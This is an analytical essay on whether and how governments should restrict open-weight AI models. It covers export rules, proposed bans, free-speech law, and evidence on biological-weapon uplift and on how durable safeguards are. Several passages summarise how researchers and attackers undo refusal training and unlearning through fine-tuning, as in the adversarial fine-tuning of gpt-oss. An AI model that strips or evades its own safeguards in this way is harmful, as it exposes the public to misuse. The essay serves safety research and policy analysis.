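Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, US export regulations exempt unclassified software that someone has made public without restricting its further distribution, for instance by posting it on a public website. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it excluded open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

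The exemption for public software does not extend to some published encryption software, or to files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The Commerce Department could presumably also exclude model weights with a specified dangerous ability. That would give it power over an American developer about to post such a model, but an exclusion added after the weights were posted would not recover copies already downloaded.

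Commerce has much more power over closed models, as it showed in June 2026. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Commerce told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order's legal basis was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog cites recent regulations suggesting that letting a foreigner use a model does not "release" its technology. But the order worked at once because one company controlled the servers. Even a legally sound order would have achieved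 almost nothing if Anthropic had already published the weights.

Export controls can also act before a model exists, by restricting the chips needed to train it. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. Amodei disagrees, and argues that without American chips, China could not build more powerful models than the United States because it makes too few chips of its own. But he also thinks distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. That is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of how quickly adversaries catch up. The three therefore disagree mostly about whether chip controls can hold China back at the frontier, and much less about how long a dangerous ability would stay scarce.

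The government is still extending the chip controls. A November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), places new restrictions on exporting chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in countries such as China. Chip controls are a blunt way to deal with open weights because they slow the training of harmless and dangerous models alike, and they do nothing about models that have already been trained.

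### What a ban on open weights would involve

People use "ban" for measures that would affect quite different groups:

| Measure | Who would have to comply | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid American developers to publish certain weights | American developers | Models published abroad |
| Forbid American businesses to use Chinese models | American businesses | Criminals, and everybody outside the country |
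| Impose sanctions on Chinese developers | Mainly people and companies under US law | Copies people have already downloaded |
| Make hosting sites and cloud companies remove a model | Companies that US law can reach | File-sharing, foreign hosts and private hardware |

In July 2026 American officials were mostly considering measures against Chinese models. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have required American companies to get a licence to use their models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now raised the possibility of sanctions. The main complaint was about distillation, since a White House official had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's leading model to train Kimi K3. Nobody offered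 these proposals as a response to the kind of risk Casado describes.

The industry's open letter came out on 24 July, four days after reports that the administration was reviving its push for a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. In the letter on Microsoft's site, the signatories cite competition and customers' control over their own data, as well as the needs of defenders. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because those models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They say targeted laws and contracts should be used to deal with copying from closed models.

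Commercial interest is at most part of the explanation. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so it gains when more people run their own. But Google and OpenAI also signed, and their best models are closed.

Amodei opposed a ban for a different reason. Forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but hardly affect terrorists or hackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He declined to sign the letter because of its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic instead asks for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales in China. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite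 against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open weights.

All of these companies opposed banning open weights as a category. It is much less clear what they would do about an individual open-weight model that failed a test. Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block the release of such a model, which is a ban on that model. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a general ban but argues that safety reviews have no force unless the government also bans models that fail. As of August, the Trump administration's voluntary review programme apparently left out open-weight models.

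Checking who downloads a model would not be a milder alternative. A Just Security essay on software exports argues that making developers verify their customers would destroy the core of open access, since a model that only approved people can download isn't really open. The developer would also have to stop approved customers from passing on copies.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

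An American limit on models would also have to survive in court. Opponents usually cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Export rules at the time restricted encryption, and the State Department refused to let him publish the program's source code or a paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protected the source code, because cryptographers use code to exchange ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

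The decision has no legal force, although other courts have often followed its reasoning. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government then settled. Another appeals court protected encryption source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third held that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking DVDs, but it upheld an order against distributing the program because the restriction was aimed at what the program did and not at any message.

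Rozenshtein thinks weights are more like object code than source code. A programmer can read source code and see the idea in it, but even an expert can't tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. He considers the objection that raw scientific data is just as unreadable and might still be protected as speech, but replies that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something. He also borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's argument that robbing a bank isn't speech, even though it may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery.

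Other lawyers disagree. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech, so restrictions on them would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. But in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, several scholars who disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy agreed that the free-speech objection to it was "quite weak". Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards the question as open but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. That seems wise, because clear standards, a deadline for officials and quick review by a judge would put little burden on a careful regulator and make it harder to block a model for political reasons.

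Congress has narrowed such a law before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to criminalise putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. This made it much closer to a use rule. Such a rule works reasonably well for instructions already in libraries. It would not help much with an open-weight model that posed a new danger, because its developer can honestly say it never meant to help a criminal.

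### What a partial limit can achieve

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with supporters of temporary limits that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. But they think defenders would gain a few months at most.

The value of delaying a model's release by a few months depends on whether defenders can use the model in that time and on when other developers publish. Suppose an American developer is ready in January to publish a model that finds serious flaws in hospital software, and a foreign developer will publish an equally good one in May. Delaying the American release gives hospitals four months. Their software suppliers can repair many of the flaws in that time if they have access to the model. Without that access, attackers find the same flaws in May. The delay also achieves nothing if the foreign developer would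 have published first.

Kapoor and Narayanan's deeper worry is that a limit that only partly works will lead to stricter ones. They argue that to keep an ability scarce for long, a government would have to license releases, restrict open weights and eventually restrict even online access to capable models. They ask where supporters of limits would stop. That is a fair question, and a trigger with a fixed response and an end date would largely answer it.

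MacCarthy is more optimistic about enforcement. People mostly get model weights from sites such as Hugging Face and often run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He says a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary people and companies would avoid it. He compares this with bans on guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material. Guns are a poor comparison because nobody can copy one for free, but the other two are digital, and the law does make them harder to find.

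Removing a model from popular sites stops only casual users, so it helps most when many people each do some damage. Cloud companies are better placed to stop a single determined group, because the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, as Webster notes. But a cloud company can't block a banned model unless it knows what its customers are running, and many customers rent computers because they want to keep their work private. A small model that runs on an ordinary computer would also escape this control.

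MacCarthy thinks the real enforcement problem is developers and computers outside American jurisdiction, and his remedy is to agree on limits with China. The two governments already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres. He thinks they could also cooperate on AI where their common interest is narrow and technical. The United States would have more leverage, in his view, if it required every model, foreign or domestic, to meet its safety rules before entering the American market. Amodei also thinks China might accept limited cooperation against biological weapons, since they would endanger China too. Beijing's discussions about its own controls make such an agreement seem somewhat less far-fetched. But neither government could easily verify that the other was holding back its models for safety rather than to keep an advantage.

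### A fourth condition for the threshold

The problem of enforcement adds a fourth condition to Casado's three, that the proposed rule must be able to reduce the risk.

This condition partly conflicts with the one about containment. A government has good reason to stop a release because nobody can recall published weights. But if another developer is about to publish weights with the same ability, the rule will achieve very little, because the ability will soon be beyond recall anyway. A rule on publishing weights can therefore meet both conditions only while few developers have the ability and the governments involved have power over nearly all of them.

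The rule has to leave people safer overall, after counting both the attackers and the defenders who lose access to a model. It can do this without working perfectly, just as laws against theft are worth having even though they don't prevent every theft. A delay can pass this test if defenders use the time well, even though the model eventually comes out.

Chinese open models undermine some American rules much more than others. A duty to test American models gives officials information even if China publishes everything. Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do almost nothing to prevent terrorism, however well the government enforced it. A purely American ban on publishing dangerous model weights would probably achieve little while Chinese developers lead in open models. But if the Chinese government stopped foreigners from downloading the country's best models, the same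 ban could become one of the main things keeping a dangerous ability off the internet.

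## What would show that a risk exists

Even if a government can enforce a rule, the rule is justified only if there is a risk for it to reduce. Casado's first two conditions are that someone has shown the risk exists and that it is new compared with existing computer systems. Biological weapons are a hard case for both. The harm could be enormous, but much of the relevant knowledge was in libraries and on websites long before language models existed. Nobody can safely run the ideal test that Karnofsky described.

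Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, which ranges from a model's answers to exam questions to reports of actual crimes. People who disagree about AI and biology are often looking at different kinds of evidence.

### Tests of what a model knows

Exam results are the easiest kind of evidence to collect. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, writes exams about practical laboratory work. Each question in its Virology Capabilities Test lists four to ten statements about a laboratory problem, and a model gets the mark only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

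Models now do very well on these exams. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others. Beam answered 52 percent of the virology questions correctly, while experts answered 21 percent correctly. On a companion exam about pathogens that could serve as weapons, all 13 models beat the typical expert, which takes a score of 31 percent. Beam scored highest, with 61 percent.

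A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is good evidence of safety only if the model is performing as well as it can. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the same model beat an estimate of the expert score after researchers trained it to comply and gave it extra training in biology. Testing only the released version of an open-weight model may therefore measure its willingness to answer rather than its ability.

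A good score can mislead too, because many people who could pass a written exam on laboratory work would fail at the work itself. An exam also stops being informative once every model passes it. The five best models on the pathogen exam scored within one percentage point of each other, so their scores are very little help in judging which is most dangerous.

### Comparing models with experts on whole tasks

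A better test has the model carry out tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models software tools and tasks with several steps, such as designing pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together. The leading models match or exceed human experts on these tasks. In a real laboratory, one OpenAI model also wrote and ran the instructions for a robot that assembled DNA. People often say that a lack of hands-on skill stops amateurs, and a robot could supply some of that skill, although a typical amateur does not own one.

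These tests are small, so people can draw quite different conclusions from the same numbers. Beam tried ten DNA designs, three times each. It succeeded in 23 of the 28 attempts it finished, which put it eleventh among the 13 models, but it solved every design at least once. Its success on every design is the more worrying result if an attacker can try again. However, a computer checked the designs, and nobody ordered the DNA or tried to assemble it.

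Comparing a model with experts can exaggerate the danger if the test understates what experts can do. Specialists answering questions in their own fields got well under half of SecureBio's questions right, and they presumably do better at work. The comparison can also hide a danger. Even after its extra training, gpt-oss was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, but a model only has to be better than a search engine to help a beginner.

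### Trials of uplift

To find out whether a model helps people, researchers have to watch people use it. In a controlled trial of uplift, they randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give both groups the internet but only one the model, and compare how well they do. This design closely fits Casado's second condition, since the group without the model can use only existing computer systems.

The early trials were reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 improved accuracy on tasks related to biological threats mildly at most. The research organisation RAND asked teams to plan attacks and found no significant difference between the plans made with and without a language model. Both studies dealt with information and plans on paper, and used models that are now very old.

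A more recent study found a large effect. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

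That is good evidence that models add something new, at least for work that people can do at a desk. Somebody making a weapon would also have to work in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of laboratory work ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

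The participants then had 39 sessions of four hours each to complete five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless. Nobody taught the participants techniques or told them which supplies to use, and the inventory they chose from included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

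Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Task | Succeeded with the internet only (76 people) | Succeeded with the internet and AI (77 people) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.76 |
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 0.33 |
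| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 0.29 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these p-values is that low. The result for growing cells came closest. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant (80 percent versus 63 percent), but this was one of several comparisons, so chance is a fairly plausible explanation.

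Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.6 times.

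The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when participants had to assemble DNA, they often produced wrong sequences and suggested the wrong supplies. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less confident in its usefulness, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

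### What the null result can exclude

Only nine people completed all three central tasks, too few for a precise comparison. "No significant difference" can mean that the models didn't help, or that they did but the trial was too small to show it.

It is possible to work out roughly how large an effect a trial can detect. Suppose that researchers want at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real effect. The smallest difference they can reliably detect is then about

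2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

where p₁ is the success rate without AI, p₂ is the rate with AI, and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 comes from the two requirements on errors. With 77 people in each group and 5 percent succeeding unaided, setting p₂ at 20 percent gives a detectable difference of about 15 percentage points. Such a trial would therefore reliably notice a rise from 5 to about 20 percent, but could easily miss a smaller one.

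The trial's own figures give nearly the same answer. The unaided success rate was 6.6 percent, which makes the uncertainty slightly larger. But Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI improved performance, not whether it also worsened it, which lowers the multiplier from 2.8 to about 2.5. The smallest detectable difference is then about 13 points, so the success rate with AI would again have had to reach about 20 percent, or three times the unaided rate.

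Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, their trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Even if AI had tripled the odds, they would have missed it about a quarter of the time. They had expected the tasks to be much easier and had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it.

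These calculations estimate what the trial could detect, without using its result. The result rules out somewhat more, because the AI group did slightly worse on the main measure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. A rise to 20 percent is therefore unlikely, but a doubling to 13 percent is still barely compatible with the data. A similar trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably.

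This trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not transform what most novices could do in eight weeks, but it is not proof that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory. Whether a doubling would matter depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and how many of them would otherwise fail, which no laboratory trial can measure.

The trial could also mislead in either direction for reasons unrelated to its size. It may overstate what attackers can do, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials. They also did the tasks separately, and some of the tasks were easier than the real ones. The trial may understate how useful the models are, because the training lasted only four hours and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate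 of the worst case. The models have also improved a great deal since the trial.

At least one developer, Reflection AI, has run a trial with 2026 models. It compared ten novices using Beam with ten using Kimi K3, outside a laboratory, but had no group without AI. The comparison can help show whether Beam is more dangerous than a model people can already download, but not whether either model is more useful than the internet. The trial was also small. If researchers counted only success and failure, and nobody in one group succeeded, at least four of the ten people in the other would have to succeed for even a one-sided test to find a significant difference.

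### Making the model as dangerous as possible

Uplift trials usually test a model as its developer made it, but an attacker who has the weights can modify it first. So before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and more than a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without damaging its abilities. Then they trained it to do biology research with a web browser, using public datasets, OpenAI's own data and laboratory instructions with mistakes inserted by another model. They trained the model for hacking in a similar way.

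OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" risk level, at which it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company also asked whether publishing the weights would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The first question compares the model with a fixed level of danger, and the second compares it with models that people already have.

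To compare the altered gpt-oss with a fixed level, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it was one point ahead. They also compared it with three other open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the best of the four, though often only slightly. When gpt-oss didn't have the extra training and browser, an existing open model usually performed at or near its level. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach High, and the company released gpt-oss.

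This was a much more serious test than asking the published version dangerous questions. Wallace and colleagues may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added, since they did not give the rival models the same harmful training. But they concede that they may not have found the model's full potential, because their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple. Attackers can also keep the weights for years and apply methods that didn't exist in 2025.

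The study is weaker in another respect, because it measures only how an altered model performs on tests. Most of those tests were questions about biology, which have their usual weaknesses, and no novice used the altered model in a laboratory. The most informative study would combine the two methods by altering the model and then giving it to novices for a set of safe tasks. It would also be expensive and require guarding the altered model very carefully.

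### What real incidents can show

A real incident is the only evidence that removes all doubt about whether a harm can happen, but in biology the first case could be a catastrophe. For other harms, incidents have been decisive. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined how people use open image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. They found several incidents with clear victims and judged that open models had added considerably to the risk. The paper's 25 authors included Dawn Song, the researcher Casado relies on, and Arvind Narayanan, so the group was unlikely to exaggerate the dangers of open models.

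Even an incident doesn't show by itself that AI made the difference. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before open image models existed, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram produced more than 100,000 such images of women with older techniques. The case against open models is that they made this easier, because people can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and once somebody has shared the fine-tuned model, others can use it with little skill. Similarly, if the police found that a would-be poisoner had consulted a chatbot, they would still have to ask what that person could have learned from a search engine.

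A lack of incidents is also weak evidence of safety when few people attempt a crime. An absence of biological attacks using AI could mean that the models are useless for the purpose, that hardly anybody has tried, or that those who tried failed at some other stage. Each explanation would lead to a different forecast for the next model.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

To make arguments about marginal risk easier to check, Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps. Applied to biological weapons and open-weight models, using the evidence above, they look like this:

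1. Identify the threat and who is behind it. Suppose it is a person without laboratory training who wants to make a dangerous virus.
2. Describe the risk without open models. This person already has the internet. With nothing else, about one novice in fifteen completed the central tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, though in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped.
3. Describe the existing defences. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and some materials are hard to buy.
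4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Models help novices greatly with biology on a computer. In the laboratory, models from 2025 brought at most a modest benefit, and they were closed models. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was slightly ahead of other open models on some tests.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Better screening would help against any model, but vaccines and other defences against a new virus can take years.
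6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The laboratory evidence is more than a year old, nobody has tested novices there with a model altered to be dangerous, and a trained biologist might benefit more than a novice or less.

On this evidence, open models plausibly add to the risk of biological weapons, but nobody has shown by how much. The evidence is weakest on the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The study on biological weapons did not establish how great the existing risk was or what open models added to it. They caution that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger.

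The steps leave open the important question of what to compare the model with. Casado compares AI with existing computer systems, so the fair comparison is a novice with a search engine. Reflection AI compares Beam with other open-weight models. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the release does not materially add to what comparable models already make possible. That can be true even though Beam scored higher than any other model on the pathogen exam and far higher than the typical expert.

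Both comparisons are useful, but for different decisions. The comparison with other open models shows whether blocking Beam would achieve anything. The comparison with a search engine is needed to decide whether open models as a group have created a new risk, because a developer can always point to the previous release if the only comparison is with other open models. Wallace and colleagues also recommend looking at the absolute level of risk, because small increases add up from one release to the next.

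Kapoor and colleagues point out that the framework doesn't cover how to weigh the benefits of publishing a model against the risks, and that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It is a good way to find the gaps in an argument, but a legislator can't use it to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

### "Shown" and "cannot rule out"

Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out a danger. Casado's threshold is much more demanding because it requires someone to have shown that a danger exists.

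The difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. If the trial by Hong and colleagues were the only evidence about a new model, someone who accepts Casado's threshold would say that the researchers looked for an effect and didn't find a significant one, so there is no case for a rule. Someone who applies Anthropic's standard would say that the model might have doubled the success rate, so the developer should add safeguards. Both would be reading the trial correctly, but they disagree about which side should prevail when the evidence is inconclusive.

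Under the "shown" standard, people who want a rule must produce evidence of the risk, and a test too weak to detect it counts in the developer's favour. This protects developers from rules based on speculation, but it also gives them little reason to pay for better tests, since a larger trial might find a risk that a small one would miss. If "shown" means more than success at a safe substitute task, the standard may be impossible to meet in biology before a disaster happens.

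A "cannot rule out" standard requires the developer to prove that a danger is absent. This gives companies a good reason to investigate, because only strong evidence of safety will free them from costly precautions. But the standard can become impossible to meet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. The company expected that ruling out the next level of danger "may soon be difficult or impossible". In the same month David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

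If Krueger is right, a law that forbade every model whose danger nobody could rule out would eventually forbid all advanced models, including the harmless ones. That standard is therefore reasonable for light precautions but much less so for burdensome ones. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions on a closed model barely inconveniences most customers. A ban on publishing weights would place a heavy burden on researchers, hospitals and small companies, so it should require better evidence.

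Tse and colleagues make the opposite point about open weights. They argue that the triggers for an open-weight release should be more cautious, because a closed developer has other safeguards that may catch what the tests missed and so can tolerate a higher risk. This is also a good argument, and the two can be partly reconciled. A delay can be reversed, unlike the publication of weights, so a short delay should need less proof than a permanent ban.

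A legislature could avoid choosing between these two standards by deciding before a trial how large an effect would justify a restriction, and then paying for a trial large enough to detect it. If the threshold were a doubling of novices' success on safe laboratory tasks, a trial with about 500 participants would give a fairly clear answer either way. A positive result would count as showing that the risk exists, and a negative one would be much better evidence of safety than anything available now.

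The main difficulty with this is time, because Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their laboratory work ended. A government would have to start the trial as soon as a leading closed model appeared, and see the results well before publication, to have time to act on them.

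## What would show that a risk cannot be contained

Casado's third condition is that nobody can contain the technology once it is out, which may mean any of three things:

- Nobody can recall the model.
- Nobody can keep its safeguards in place.
- Nobody can stop the harm further along, for instance when a criminal tries to buy materials or spread the results.

A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, because existing copies keep working whatever the developer does. A licence gives the developer little control over how people use those copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

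A published model can't be recalled, but this matters only if the model can do serious harm, its safeguards won't last, and other defences won't stop the harm. A published chess program can't be recalled either, but it doesn't need to be, because it can't do serious harm. Judging whether safeguards will last and other defences will work requires evidence, and the answers differ from one kind of harm to another.

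### How long safeguards survive fine-tuning

Researchers often measure a safeguard's durability by the number of fine-tuning steps it takes to undo it. Each step uses a small batch of text to adjust the model's weights slightly.

By this measure, most safeguards are very weak. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps are enough to undo ordinary refusal training and "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. Researchers have designed other methods to resist tampering, and often report that these withstand thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred steps, apart from a few that last longer but tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

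This is probably because training of this kind hides knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Those examples can't have retaught the model the dangerous material, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Several hundred fine-tuning steps would not delay a competent attacker for long. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. If an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, we can therefore assume that refusals won't keep people from using that ability.

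Showing that a safeguard will hold is much harder than showing that it can fail. One successful attack is enough to prove that it can fail, but a tester whose attacks all fail has ruled out only those attacks. Most researchers test fine-tuning, but a safeguard that resists it may fail when the model is altered in another way. Developers also publish few such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release.

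### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can instead try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biology. The team came mainly from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the available text. For the others, the team first removed documents containing knowledge related to biological weapons.

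To find these documents, the researchers made a list of telling terms from about 24,000 scientific texts, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, about 8 percent of the total. The stronger filter discarded all of these. The weaker filter also discarded them for most of the training, but in the final phase a small language model read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

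O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They noticed that always picking the longest answer would get 46 percent right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version of the test in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance and showed no loss of general knowledge. The team then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly broke one of those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing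 knowledge. This is an advantage because honest users often fine-tune models and can remove a safeguard by accident.

These models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the test measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to make anything. The filtered models could also answer well when given a passage that contained the dangerous information. Adding another safeguard reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

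O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That is reassuring if the person wants a single fact, but less so if a capable model can read a hundred papers and work out what follows from them. Casper and colleagues suspect that models, like people, search a subject less well without prior knowledge of it, but they knew of no test of this in large models.

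The filter's most important limit is that undoing it costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that ten thousand steps would cost an attacker less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two processors for four runs, so one thorough run takes roughly ten processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. This assumes that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

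An attacker's main obstacle may be getting the right text. The questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would take more expertise. Anyone can rent computing power, but filtering means an attacker must also find good documents. This should stop a novice more often than a state laboratory that already has them.

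Filtering also seems to work for some kinds of danger and not others. It can remove knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, but it has done little to stop models from being abusive or complying with harmful requests. Even for knowledge, results vary, and one filter did little for gpt-oss. Hacking may be especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders learn from much the same material. Developers are still trying, and Moonshot, for example, reduced the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro.

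### Stronger filters in 2026

Several teams have since tried to improve on this, again with small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger.

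In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered the training data and periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. With a model of about a billion weights, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to undo this as to undo filtering alone, but with their smallest model the attacker needed three times as much. Even so, the absolute amount was only about two million tokens, perhaps fifteen or twenty books.

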